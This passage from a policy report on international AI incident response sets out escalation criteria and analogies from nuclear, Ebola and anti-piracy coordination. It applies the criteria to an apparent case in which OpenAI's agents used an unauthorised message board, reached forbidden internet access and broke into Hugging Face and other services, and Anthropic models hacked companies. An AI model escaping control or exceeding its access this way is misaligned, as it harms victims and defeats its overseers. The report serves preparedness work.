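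### Triggers that wait for harm, and harms that build up

Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 because most of their reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights are gone, but cannot see what happens next. By the time a victim appears, it may be too late to prevent the rest of the harm. The team would escalate before confirmed harm when three conditions hold:

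- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does.
- No single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

Other harms are easy to miss because each case is small. Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour at its peak, and the team thought each one alone might rate only 2 or 3 for severity. EU banking rules already address a similar problem by requiring banks to combine related IT failures over six months. The team's fourth criterion would combine AI incidents that occur within 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as the same model. The limit is 60 days for incidents in the same setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.

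Such limits would miss some slow campaigns, since it took months or years to connect the Russian incidents. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Even an office with every developer's reports would therefore need contact with national intelligence services.

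Some harms never stop and would keep an alarm on permanently. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering the alarm when there is an abnormal change from the usual level, as banks do when they monitor fraud. A rise to 0.1%, for example, would mean over 200,000 more people if the number of users stayed the same. But if developers choose the baseline, they decide how much harm counts as normal.

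### Applying the criteria to the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach was not among the team's ten incidents, so it is a useful additional test. The results below use only what people knew on each date.

| Date | Who knew what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team knew that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access | Discard |
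| 16 July | The public knew that AI agents of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face | Escalate if taken literally, otherwise alert |
| 19 July | OpenAI knew that its agents were active in its own network, but not that they had breached Hugging Face | Escalate, unless OpenAI was sure it could stop them |
| 21 July | The public knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI | Alert, if OpenAI could confirm that it had control |
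| 30 July | The public knew about four more services that OpenAI's agents had entered, and three companies that Anthropic's models had hacked | Escalate if the victims were in at least two countries |

The late May result is a weakness. The eighth criterion covers only near misses that would have caused severe harm, and a message board does not appear to be one. An early sign of escape could therefore go unreported outside the team that noticed it.

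On 16 July AI was clearly involved, but the known damage was probably below level 4. Hugging Face had closed the way in, and nobody had confirmed harm in a second country. The decision depended on the third criterion. Nobody knew who the developer was, so nobody could confirm that it could stop the agents. That was enough to escalate if officials read the criterion literally. If they had instead made the allowance that the team made for the defamatory agent, they would have reached the eighth criterion and probably issued an alert, because intruders on a platform that hosts other people's models could have done far more damage.

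The case for escalation was strongest between 16 and 20 July, when outsiders knew least, and it weakened once OpenAI identified its agents. A body that had waited for all the facts would have acted after most of the danger had passed.

In the 30 July result, the incidents could count as a pattern because different models had shown the same behaviour within 90 days. The sixth criterion poses a different problem because it calls for escalating any confirmed harm in two countries, however small. The team did not apply it that strictly to the exposed database of about 35,000 email addresses, although the exposure almost certainly affected people in several countries. A minimum level of harm would make the criterion more usable.

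### False alarms and late alarms

Gomez and colleagues recognise that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and make people trust the process less, while waiting can allow avoidable harm. Suppose that p is the probability that an incident is a real emergency, L is the harm that a late declaration would allow, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Declaring is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + L)

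If a late declaration would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should declare once the probability of a real emergency exceeds about 5%. But if they always declared at 5%, 19 out of 20 declarations would be false alarms. After a few false alarms, governments might stop responding, which would make the next real emergency worse. The WHO declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, and critics accused it of exaggerating when the disease proved milder than many had feared.

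False alarms are a bigger problem for AI because there are so many incidents. If developers recorded 20,000 minor cases of misbehaviour in a year and the criteria wrongly escalated one in a thousand, there would be 20 false emergencies.

One solution is to require less evidence for less harmful measures. If an unnecessary alert does 1% as much harm as a late response, issuing one is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is about 1%. For a shutdown that would do half as much harm as a late response if it proved unnecessary, the probability must be about 33%. The early action alert that the WHO's members rejected would therefore probably be the most useful alert level for AI.

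The risk of irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. Gomez and colleagues would start from the worst estimate of permanent damage that fits the first reports, then lower it as evidence comes in. This is reasonable for alerts and temporary restrictions, but riskier for measures that are hard to undo, such as wiping servers that investigators may need.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

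No existing official has the job of declaring an AI incident an international emergency. A declaration by the EU AI Office would carry little weight outside Europe, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council could block a declaration by that body. The network of AI institutes has more technical expertise but does not include China.

The UN Secretary-General may be the best person to declare an AI incident an international emergency. The UN Charter already allows the Secretary-General to bring threats to international peace to the Security Council, and no government can veto that step. The Secretary-General would need technical advice within hours, perhaps from a small committee drawn from the UN's scientific panel and the national institutes. This process would be faster than the WHO's, in which consulting the affected country alone can take 48 hours. A first declaration could expire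 after three days unless the committee supported renewing it.

The developer's home government should have the same rights as a country with an outbreak, which can present its case but cannot block the decision. The home government would probably hold much of the evidence, but it might also want to protect an important company.

It is doubtful that states would accept this. Eleven countries rejected the WHO's 2024 amendments. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected mostly because they thought the regulations interfered with their sovereignty. Many of the leading AI developers are based in the United States.

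In 2005, states accepted the Director-General's power to declare emergencies, probably in part because its recommendations are not binding. States would accept a similar power for AI incidents more easily if its recommendations were also non-binding, but advice alone might achieve little against an agent that is spreading quickly. Governments could agree in advance that a declaration would trigger a few modest duties: keeping their contact points staffed, having developers check whether their own agents are involved, and preserving the logs.

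## Naming a lead body before the emergency

Declaring an emergency does not settle who runs the response. For nuclear accidents, eighteen international organisations have agreed in advance that the IAEA will coordinate and have divided the other tasks among themselves. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the WHO had the mandate to lead but not the means, and the UN had to set up a new mission mid-epidemic. A lead body therefore needs the means to lead as well as the mandate, and no AI body yet has everything it would need.

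### The joint radiation plan

A reactor accident quickly requires action from people who know little about reactors. Pilots need to know which airspace to avoid, doctors have to treat radiation injuries, and somebody must decide whether milk is safe to drink. The organisations that deal with such matters formed a committee in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, according to the IAEA's *Coordination of inter-agency response*. They have had a joint plan since 2000. The seventh edition, the IAEA's *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017), took effect in March of that year. The IAEA later reported that the committee was working on a revision in March 2025.

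The sponsors include the WHO, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), INTERPOL, the European Commission and NATO's disaster response centre. The plan lists dozens of tasks and names the organisations responsible for each. These are some of them:

| Task | Responsible organisations |
|---|---|
| Activate and coordinate the joint response | IAEA |
| Receive or assess reports from governments | IAEA, WHO and its regional body for the Americas, UN Development Programme, European Commission |
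| Predict where radioactive material will drift | WMO, nuclear test-ban treaty organisation |
| Warn aircraft in flight | UN aviation agency, WMO |
| Warn ships | International Maritime Organization |
| Diagnose and treat radiation casualties | WHO and its regional body for the Americas, IAEA |
| Survey what governments outside the accident state are advising | OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) |
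| Coordinate the overall humanitarian response | UN humanitarian office (OCHA) |
| Help investigate crimes | INTERPOL, Europol |

Several organisations receive reports, but only the IAEA activates the response. This is roughly how the duties should be divided, given the arithmetic of missed signals and false alarms. The plan also keeps some overlap in medical care, where several organisations have useful expertise.

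The plan gives no organisation new powers. Each keeps its own mandate and procedures and pays its own costs. The committee decides by consensus, and a decision that needs approval from an organisation's leaders does not bind that organisation until they approve it. The IAEA leads by calling the others together and passing on information, but it cannot, for example, order the WHO to send doctors.

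In a severe accident at a nuclear power plant, the main steps are:

1. The IAEA receives the notification that the 1986 convention requires and checks with the country concerned that it is genuine. If another organisation hears an unconfirmed report first, it tells the IAEA, which asks the country about it.
2. The IAEA alerts the other organisations as well as governments, and its staff start working around the clock.
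3. The IAEA emails every country within 1,000 km of the plant and asks it to confirm receipt. Staff then phone the countries that have not answered.
4. The organisations meet by video to share what they know and to look for gaps and duplicated work. If the emergency lasts for days or weeks, they consider sending liaison officers to Vienna.
5. The IAEA assesses how the accident is likely to develop and discusses the result with the country concerned. If the two cannot agree within a reasonable time, the IAEA's Director General decides what to do next.

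A check like the phone calls in step 3 was missing in the case of the dinghy off Libya. The European Commission runs a parallel alert system and contacts any participating country that has not responded within an hour.

Organisations also try to agree on public statements about subjects that more than one of them is responsible for. If they can't agree, each should comment only on its own area. This rule is easy to follow, and it would prevent a weather agency from contradicting the WHO about cancer.

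### How the organisations practise

Every three to five years, the IAEA holds an exercise that simulates a severe emergency. The latest, in June 2025, was based on an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The scenario also included cyber threats and problems with the plant's physical security. Bulgaria and Moldova practised coordinating protective measures with Romania, and teams from seven countries measured radiation from the air and on the ground.

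Each organisation could test its own assignment. The NEA, for example, practised reporting on the measures that governments outside Romania had adopted. It then worked with the other organisations to identify gaps in the response.

A smaller exercise every two years tests the committee's procedures, especially those for public communication. Ten organisations took part in October 2024, although the plan has eighteen sponsors. The IAEA's alert website also gets regular use outside exercises. It carried information on 35 events in the year to mid-2025, so national contacts do not have to learn the system during a disaster.

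The 2017 edition covers deliberate attacks, but its list of additional actions for such cases describes what Europol and INTERPOL would contribute to the assessment as "not yet defined". An AI plan could have the same gap, because technical staff and police would have to decide together whether they were facing misuse or a loss of control.

### The plan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA activated the joint plan and, by its own account, concentrated on reaching a common understanding of the accident and coordinating public information. From the early days, its Director General consulted the heads of the WHO, the UN's food agency and the test-ban organisation. The committee briefed the organisations and coordinated their activities.

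Most of the criticism was about the information provided, not how tasks were divided. Governments and journalists complained that the IAEA was slow and mainly repeated what Japan had told it. Its emergency role did not then include predicting how an accident might develop. Governments also gave their citizens different advice. Japan had evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, while the United States told Americans to stay 80 km away. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that governments had generally not explained such differences well, which caused confusion and concern.

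Afterwards, in September 2011, the IAEA's members also made it responsible for analysing an accident and forecasting how it might develop. The NEA's survey now lets governments compare their advice. The committee also set up a working group on air and sea transport, because airlines and shipping companies had needed consistent guidance.

Fukushima was a severe accident but a fairly easy test of international leadership. Most of the harm was in one rich country with a working government, and it was always clear which country the accident had happened in. The case is good evidence that a lead body can bring other organisations together quickly, but weaker evidence that one could cope with a government that was hiding the facts or had lost control of its territory.

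### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus in March 2014. On 31 March, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) warned that the outbreak's geographic spread was unprecedented. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small. In June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control.

By then, WHO officials were discussing an emergency declaration. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that some feared the affected countries would see a declaration as a hostile act. When the WHO declared the emergency on 8 August, more than four months had passed since MSF's first warning and more than 900 people had died.

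The WHO was also short of money and staff. It had cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. On 18 September the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. The next day the General Assembly welcomed the Secretary-General's plan for the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the first UN mission for a health emergency.

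UNMEER was based in Accra, Ghana, outside the three worst-affected countries. It aimed to isolate and treat 70% of patients and ensure that 70% of burials were safe within 60 days. It brought high-level political attention to the epidemic and helped with transport and supplies. But it had to find staff and offices while the epidemic was at its worst, and aid workers had to learn a new chain of command. The mission largely bypassed the systems that OCHA and the humanitarian agencies already had for coordinating in a disaster. It closed on 31 July 2015 and handed leadership of the UN's work to the WHO. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths.

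The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed the WHO's performance. It reported in July 2015 that the delay in declaring an emergency had been unjustifiable and that the WHO lacked the capacity and organisational culture for a full emergency response. Less than a quarter of the WHO's programme budget came from members' compulsory contributions, and it had no core funds for emergencies. The panel proposed a contingency fund of $100 million. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members had also ignored its advice by imposing travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended.

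The panel still wanted the WHO to lead in future health emergencies. It advised against creating another full UN mission, and suggested a special envoy when a crisis needed more political attention and money. A UN panel under Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, reached a similar conclusion in early 2016. It wanted the WHO's regional directors to answer to its Director-General in a serious outbreak, and the Director-General to answer to the UN Secretary-General. It also thought the contingency fund should have at least $300 million.

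Nobody can say how many lives an earlier or better lead would have saved. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October 2014, when UNMEER was just starting, and changes in local burial practices probably contributed. The Ebola countries were also much poorer than Japan, so differences in health systems partly explain the contrast with Fukushima. But the six-week delay between the WHO's declaration and the creation of the mission was clearly a result of not having a capable lead beforehand.

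### Clusters and the provider of last resort

The system that UNMEER bypassed dates from 2005, when the UN and the main aid agencies were unhappy with their responses to the Darfur crisis and the Indian Ocean tsunami. They divided humanitarian aid into sectors, called clusters, and named a global lead for each. The WHO was put in charge of health, the UN children's fund of water and sanitation, and the World Food Programme of transport and supplies. In a disaster, the lead brings together the organisations in its sector, finds out who is working where, and looks for people nobody is helping.

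The lead is also the "provider of last resort". If it finds a critical gap, it first asks the other organisations to fill it. If none does, the lead must fill it itself, provided it has safe access and enough money. If it lacks either, it must keep pressing governments and donors for what it needs.

This rule addresses the volunteer's dilemma because everyone knows in advance who must act if the others hold back. Its exceptions are understandable, since no agency can spend money it lacks or send staff through a battle. But they make the promise weakest in the crises that other organisations are most likely to avoid.

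A 2010 evaluation commissioned by the agencies themselves looked at clusters in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the Palestinian territories and Uganda. It found that they had improved coverage in some sectors, made gaps easier to identify and reduced duplication. However, they often shut out national and local organisations, and some spent too much time on meetings. Coordination between clusters was poor, so dividing a response into sectors had moved some of the gaps to the boundaries between them.

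These findings depend heavily on the judgement of people who worked in the system, because the same disaster could not be repeated for comparison. They are still more encouraging than the record of improvised arrangements. The poor coordination between clusters is a particular concern for an AI incident. Even if each team did its own job well, a cyber team could restore a hospital's computers while the people investigating the model were still waiting for the logs on those computers.

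### The procedure for epidemics

In West Africa, many officials treated Ebola as a health matter and brought in the wider humanitarian system late. The humanitarian agencies wrote a procedure for infectious diseases in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Under this procedure, the UN's emergency relief coordinator uses the WHO's assessment of the outbreak to decide whether all the agencies should scale up, after consulting the WHO's Director-General and the heads of the other agencies. They consider the scale, complexity and urgency of the crisis, the capacity to respond, and the risk of failing to help.

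The agencies used it in May 2019 for another Ebola epidemic, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak was then ten months old, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until July. The agencies could therefore start a larger response without waiting for that declaration.

That month the UN also appointed a separate Ebola coordinator, David Gressly, who had been a senior official in its peacekeeping mission there. The WHO kept control of the health work, while Gressly dealt with security, politics and support for the response. There was a good reason to split the lead, although it looks like a return to the arrangement of 2014. Armed groups were attacking health workers, and the WHO could not make the area safe by itself. Such a split can work if both sides know which decisions are theirs.

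### What a lead body needs

The nuclear and health cases suggest five conditions.

The lead body needs a trigger, so that it knows when to start and others know that it has started. The IAEA can act on a government's message and can check unconfirmed reports. In 2014 the WHO's trigger was declaring an international emergency, which officials feared would anger governments. A lead should therefore be able to start coordinating before anyone makes such a declaration.

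The nuclear organisations each pay for their own part, which works because they mainly contribute information, advice and small teams. The Ebola response required treatment centres, vehicles and thousands of workers. In 2015 the WHO set up a contingency fund that can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours. With even a modest fund, a lead body can start work while donors are still deciding.

Phone numbers and plans are of little use without trained staff who can leave their ordinary jobs. The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) had to find many of its staff after the outbreak had peaked in some places.

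A lead body needs access to the site and the evidence. The IAEA sends teams only with the agreement of the country that needs help, and that country directs their work on its territory. In the Congo, the WHO needed others to make access safe.

Chatham House found that responses fragment or stall when others contest the leader's authority. It said the WHO, already weakened and without means of enforcement, could not become an effective coordinator during COVID-19. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when the 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, but it could coordinate the British response because people trusted its technical skill. Even so, some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. No institution had the authority or a prepared procedure to lead the response across borders.

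Acceptance seems to be the hardest condition to create quickly. Governments can transfer money in a day, and agencies can lend staff within a week, but the nuclear organisations have been building acceptance through meetings since 1986. Acceptance also affects the other conditions, since governments are unlikely to send staff or evidence to a body they do not trust.

No AI body meets all five conditions:

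| Condition | Closest existing AI or cyber body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EU AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents | A report does not start an international response |
| Money | None with a known international emergency fund | Money that a lead could spend on the first day |
| Staff | National cyber teams | Most have little expertise in advanced models and no duty to help abroad |
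| Access | EU AI Office by law; national AI institutes by agreement with developers | The Office's powers stop at the EU market, and the institutes' agreements were made for testing |
| Acceptance | The worldwide association of cyber teams, FIRST | It has no mandate to lead governments, and its trust is mostly among technicians |

Different bodies have different strengths, so a joint plan might achieve more than a new organisation. The plan could assign the cyber teams to trace an agent and restore victims' systems, the AI institutes to assess the model, INTERPOL to find suspects, and the WHO to deal with health effects. These bodies could keep their mandates and budgets, as the nuclear organisations do. The difficult part would be deciding who activates the plan. Two treaties had already given the IAEA its central role in the nuclear field, so the nuclear plan only had to set out the details.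 For an AI plan, governments would at least need to authorise one office to call the others together.

A provider of last resort would be harder to agree on. If an AI agent attacked hospitals in a country without a response team, somebody would have to send engineers and pay for them. Few cyber teams would accept an unlimited duty to do this. They might accept a limited one, such as sending a few engineers for two weeks, if a common fund covered the cost.

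### Reactors stay put, and models do not

The nuclear plan depends heavily on what governments know before an accident. They know where the reactors are, who operates them and which countries are within 1,000 km. A copy of an AI model can run in any data centre with suitable chips and cause harm at any distance. If the model's weights are public, thousands of copies may be running, and nobody has a list of them.

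The plan also assumes an "accident state" that can supply information and take charge on its own territory. In an AI incident, several states may fit that description, and when Hugging Face disclosed its breach, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified any of them. A lead body that had to wait for the right government to ask for help could not have acted then.

Some lesser-known parts of the nuclear plan fit AI better. They cover radiation sources with no known owner, unexplained traces of radioactivity, and nuclear-powered satellites that are about to fall to Earth. When a satellite is about to fall, the launching state has to warn others, the UN's space office gathers predictions of the impact site, and the IAEA informs the countries at risk. The organisations can prepare without knowing where the satellite will land. An AI plan could similarly give the first tasks to whoever has the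 information, and settle later which government is responsible.

Epidemics are closer to AI incidents in another respect, because a virus copies itself and an outbreak can restart from a single missed case. But health officials usually have days or weeks to trace contacts, while an agent that can copy itself may need only minutes to spread. UNMEER took six weeks to create, and even the IAEA's 36-hour exercise may be too slow a model for some AI incidents. However, a developer that still controls the servers can stop every copy on them at once, which is not possible with epidemics or nuclear accidents.

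In an AI incident, the company with the best information may compete with the companies it needs to warn, so the lead body would need direct contacts at the developers and the large cloud companies as well as in governments. It would also need a way to reach them that does not depend on the cloud or the systems under attack, just as the nuclear organisations keep fax as a backup for their alert website.

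## Coordinating when no body can be put in charge

Governments may never agree on a lead body for AI incidents, especially one that both the United States and China would accept. Organisations can still coordinate without a common superior, but some do it much better than others. The EU and NATO share most of their members, yet a dispute between two countries has limited their formal cooperation for two decades. Off Somalia, Chinese, Indian, American and European warships shared their plans for years without a common commander. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Their earlier crisis lines often failed when relations were bad, so the new arrangement will probably need regular use in quiet times.

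### Three ways to use an overlap

When two organisations overlap, a government's options depend on which of them it belongs to and what it wants from them. Hofmann (2018), in *The politics of overlapping organizations*, used these two factors to explain three strategies:

- Hostage-taking: a state that belongs to only one organisation blocks its cooperation with the other, often because of a separate dispute. It can do this wherever decisions need everyone's consent.
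- Forum-shopping: a state that belongs to both takes the task to the one that suits it better.
- Brokering: a state that belongs to both wants them to work together, so it looks for informal ways around the obstacles.

The EU and NATO provide examples of all three. Both have their headquarters in Brussels, and 23 countries now belong to both. Under the Berlin Plus agreement of March 2003, the EU can use NATO's planners and command structure, and can ask for its equipment, in operations that NATO does not want to run itself. The EU used the agreement in 2003 for a small mission in what is now North Macedonia, and has used it since December 2004 for a larger one in Bosnia.

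The EU has not used the agreement anywhere else. Cyprus joined the EU in May 2004. Turkey, which belongs to NATO but not the EU, does not recognise the Cypriot government and has kept troops in the north of the island since 1974. Turkey refuses to let NATO share secrets with Cyprus, and Cyprus blocks closer defence ties between Turkey and the EU, which made both countries hostage-takers in Hofmann's sense. The EU would not leave one of its own members out of meetings, so for years the two organisations' ambassadors could formally discuss little except Bosnia.

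The 2005 airlift to Darfur, in western Sudan, is a case of forum-shopping. The African Union was enlarging its peacekeeping force there and needed aircraft to bring in troops. France wanted the EU to organise the flights, while the United States wanted NATO to do it. Neither side gave way, so each organisation ran its own airlift, the EU from Eindhoven in the Netherlands and NATO from its military headquarters in Belgium. The African Union had to coordinate the two from an office in Addis Ababa. The troops arrived, with NATO's flights alone carrying almost 5,000 between July and October, so the main drawback was duplicated planning.

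In Afghanistan, the lack of a formal agreement between the EU and NATO caused problems for people in the field. The EU opened a police training mission there in 2007, when NATO was leading the international military force. The trainers needed protection, transport and medical evacuation, but Turkey blocked a formal agreement, so the EU had to make separate arrangements with the countries that ran military bases in the provinces. These arrangements worked to a degree, but they took time, and the support a trainer could expect depended on which country ran the nearest base.

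Hofmann found that hostage-taking had delayed troops, wasted resources and left people unsure what support they would have. The brokers could only improvise solutions. Britain was a key broker, according to a summary of her article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, and Hofmann expected such solutions to become harder once Britain left the EU.

The Cyprus dispute is unusually bitter, so the EU and NATO may be a worse case than most, but the membership of AI bodies is similarly divided. The United States belongs to the network of AI institutes and China does not, while China would lead the proposed organisation in Shanghai. Each country could stop its own organisation from sharing an agent's logs with the other until it won concessions on chips or Taiwan. Countries that belonged to both organisations could mediate. Singapore and Kenya, for example, helped found the network and could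 also join the Shanghai organisation.

### Officials who cooperate anyway

When governments block formal cooperation, the organisations' staff often find other ways to work together, such as meeting informally, briefing each other and drafting joint documents. Hoeffler and Hofmann's *Organizational Overlap and Bureaucratic Actors* (2024) argues that political deadlock can even give officials more to do, provided some governments quietly want the work to continue. The paper draws on field research in the EU and NATO since 2005, including 11 interviews with people who had drafted the two organisations' joint declarations or raised concerns about them.

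The European Commission gained the most influence, although it had only a limited role in defence. NATO's obvious partners were the EU's diplomatic service and military staff, which had the formal responsibility and the expertise. Hoeffler and Hofmann attribute the Commission's gain to its having its own budget and being able to make many decisions without asking the member states. NATO's staff preferred a partner that did not have to check with 27 governments at every step.

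For AI incidents, this suggests that bodies will coordinate informally with whoever can act quickly. The EU AI Office could benefit because it is part of the Commission. This arrangement would be useful if speed were the main problem, but in Hoeffler and Hofmann's account, expertise counts for less than money and freedom to decide, so the most convenient partner may not be the one that best understands the model.

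Informal cooperation also depends on particular people. An engineer in London may know whom to call in Singapore, but the contact can be lost when either of them changes jobs. And officials can share only what their governments allow, so a friendly relationship would not by itself get a model's confidential logs across a border.

### Sharing plans off Somalia

In 2008 Somali pirates began hijacking large ships in the Gulf of Aden, which carries much of the trade between Europe and Asia. The EU, NATO and a coalition led by the United States each sent a naval force. China, India, Russia, Japan and others sent ships under their own command. UN Security Council resolutions allowed states to pursue pirates into Somali waters with the Somali government's consent, but nobody had authority over all the navies.

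They coordinated through meetings called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction, or SHADE, which began in Bahrain in December 2008. Deconfliction means that independent actors share their plans so that they do not collide or repeat each other's work. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Naval officers and shipping representatives met every few months. The multinational forces took turns in the chair, and decisions did not bind anyone.
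2. Merchant ships used a recommended corridor through the Gulf of Aden. The multinational forces divided it into areas to patrol, while China and several other countries escorted convoys along it.
3. Between meetings, the navies could exchange messages over an unclassified internet chat system called Mercury. A ship that received a distress call could tell the others, and the nearest could respond.
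4. From 2012, China, India and Japan adjusted their convoy timetables each quarter so that departures were better spread out. One country's timetable served as the reference for the others. South Korea joined later that year.

This was possible because each navy wanted the pirates gone and had to reveal very little. Convoy timetables were not military secrets, since merchant captains needed them anyway. China could attend without placing its ships under an American or European commander. The Cyprus dispute also mattered less because, although the EU and NATO had no formal agreement for the operation, both ran their missions from the same British base at Northwood, near London, where their staff could talk informally.

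SHADE's contribution to the decline of piracy is harder to judge. These are the International Maritime Bureau's approximate counts of attacks by Somali pirates:

| Year | Attacks | Ships hijacked | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 218 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
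| 2014 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | – |

Attacks nearly doubled in the first full year of the meetings and stayed above 200 for two more years, partly because pirates moved from the patrolled gulf into the open Indian Ocean. Naval coordination therefore did not end piracy by itself. However, the share of attacks that succeeded fell sharply before the number of attacks did, which is consistent with patrols and better-prepared crews making hijacking harder.

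The spread of private armed guards fits the timing of the later collapse better. Guards became common on merchant ships around 2011, and no ship carrying them is known to have been hijacked by Somali pirates in that period. But owners who hired guards may also have taken other precautions, such as sailing faster, fitting razor wire and building a safe room for the crew. In May 2012 the EU force attacked pirate equipment on shore for the first time, while courts in many countries were jailing pirates and authorities in parts of Somalia were starting to act against them.

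These changes overlapped so much that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Guards were probably the biggest reason piracy collapsed after 2011, but they worked better with navies nearby, and crews locked in safe rooms still needed someone to rescue them. Pirates began hijacking ships again in late 2023, after patrols had shrunk and fewer ships carried guards, so the earlier measures had suppressed piracy without removing its causes.

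SHADE is better evidence that rivals can work in the same space without a commander. An equivalent for AI incidents could begin with a short shared list of the servers an agent has used, noting which ones each team plans to shut down and when. This would help prevent one team from wiping a server that another was watching for evidence. The list would reveal less than the model itself or a full account of how it escaped, either of which a rival could use to learn about the model's capabilities.

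Sharing plans would not fill every gap, however. SHADE could show that nobody was covering a stretch of sea, but could not order a navy to go there. Cyber teams could likewise discover that nobody was helping a hospital, and all still decline to help. Events at sea also moved slowly enough for the navies to organise. A meeting every few months would be useless against an AI agent that spreads in minutes, so the chat system is a better model for AI than the meetings.

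### Who talked to whom in three crises

Bravo-Laguna (2024), in *Crisis management from a relational perspective*, found that the amount of contact did not distinguish successful crisis responses from a failed one. The study compared responses to three crises: the Icelandic ash cloud that closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010, the West African Ebola epidemic, and Cyclones Idai and Kenneth, which hit Mozambique in 2019. Bravo-Laguna judged each response against similar crises, and counted the ash cloud and cyclone responses as successes and the Ebola response as a failure.

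Senior officials from each organisation received a list of the others and marked those with which they had exchanged information. Every organisation replied for the ash cloud and the cyclones, and 42 of 48 did for Ebola. Each answer created a link from one organisation to another. The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist:

density = links / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of organisations. For Ebola this was 720 / (42 × 41), or about 42%.

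| | Ash cloud | Ebola | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 24 | 42 | 23 |
| Density | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| Average steps between two organisations | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Formal links that both sides reported | 80% | 41% | 72% |

The failed response falls between the two successes in network density and average distance. All three networks had a well-connected core, and other organisations tended to contact the international bodies. During the Ebola epidemic, 34 of the other 41 organisations named the WHO as a contact, more than named any other organisation. The WHO's central position evidently did not make up for its lack of money and staff.

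The main difference was in who communicated with whom. Bravo-Laguna used a statistical model that tests whether particular kinds of links are more common than the rest of the network would lead one to expect. Its coefficients describe the logarithm of the odds, so e raised to the coefficient gives the change in the odds themselves. For links from charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to international organisations, the results were:

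- Ebola: e^(−0.67) = 0.51, about half the odds of the reference links, which ran from international organisations to governments
- Cyclones: e^0.96 = 2.6, more than two and a half times those odds

NGOs were also less likely to report contact with governments during the Ebola epidemic. That is a serious weakness when a charity is treating the patients and warning that the outbreak is unprecedented, as in early 2014. In the ash cloud crisis, private companies had unusually strong links to international organisations. Engine manufacturers, which do not normally help make aviation policy, supplied the expertise that regulators needed to decide how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through.

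AI developers would be in a similar position to the engine manufacturers, because they know what their systems can do and tolerate. But the manufacturers had little reason to hide a volcanic eruption, while a developer whose agent has escaped may want to conceal the incident to protect its reputation. Regulators would therefore also need links to the victims, the cloud companies and independent researchers.

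The table's last row compares the survey with formal links confirmed by official documents. In the Ebola response, both of the linked organisations reported only 41% of those links. Some officials may have forgotten them, but it may also be that one side believed it was cooperating while the other barely noticed.

The study covers only three networks, so its findings are suggestive at best. Ebola was probably a harder problem than an ash cloud that eventually dispersed on its own, and an easier crisis may itself allow better communication. None of the crises was man-made. Bravo-Laguna expected states' strategies to matter little in a crisis because urgent threats leave little room for disputes. The rival airlifts for Darfur suggest otherwise, so the study's advice on communication applies best where the participants already want the same outcome.

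### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Keeping the subjects apart was sensible because it made it harder for either side to withhold agreement on the alert system over the chip dispute.

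Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the idea that week in Washington. The two governments published nearly identical descriptions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted side by side. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

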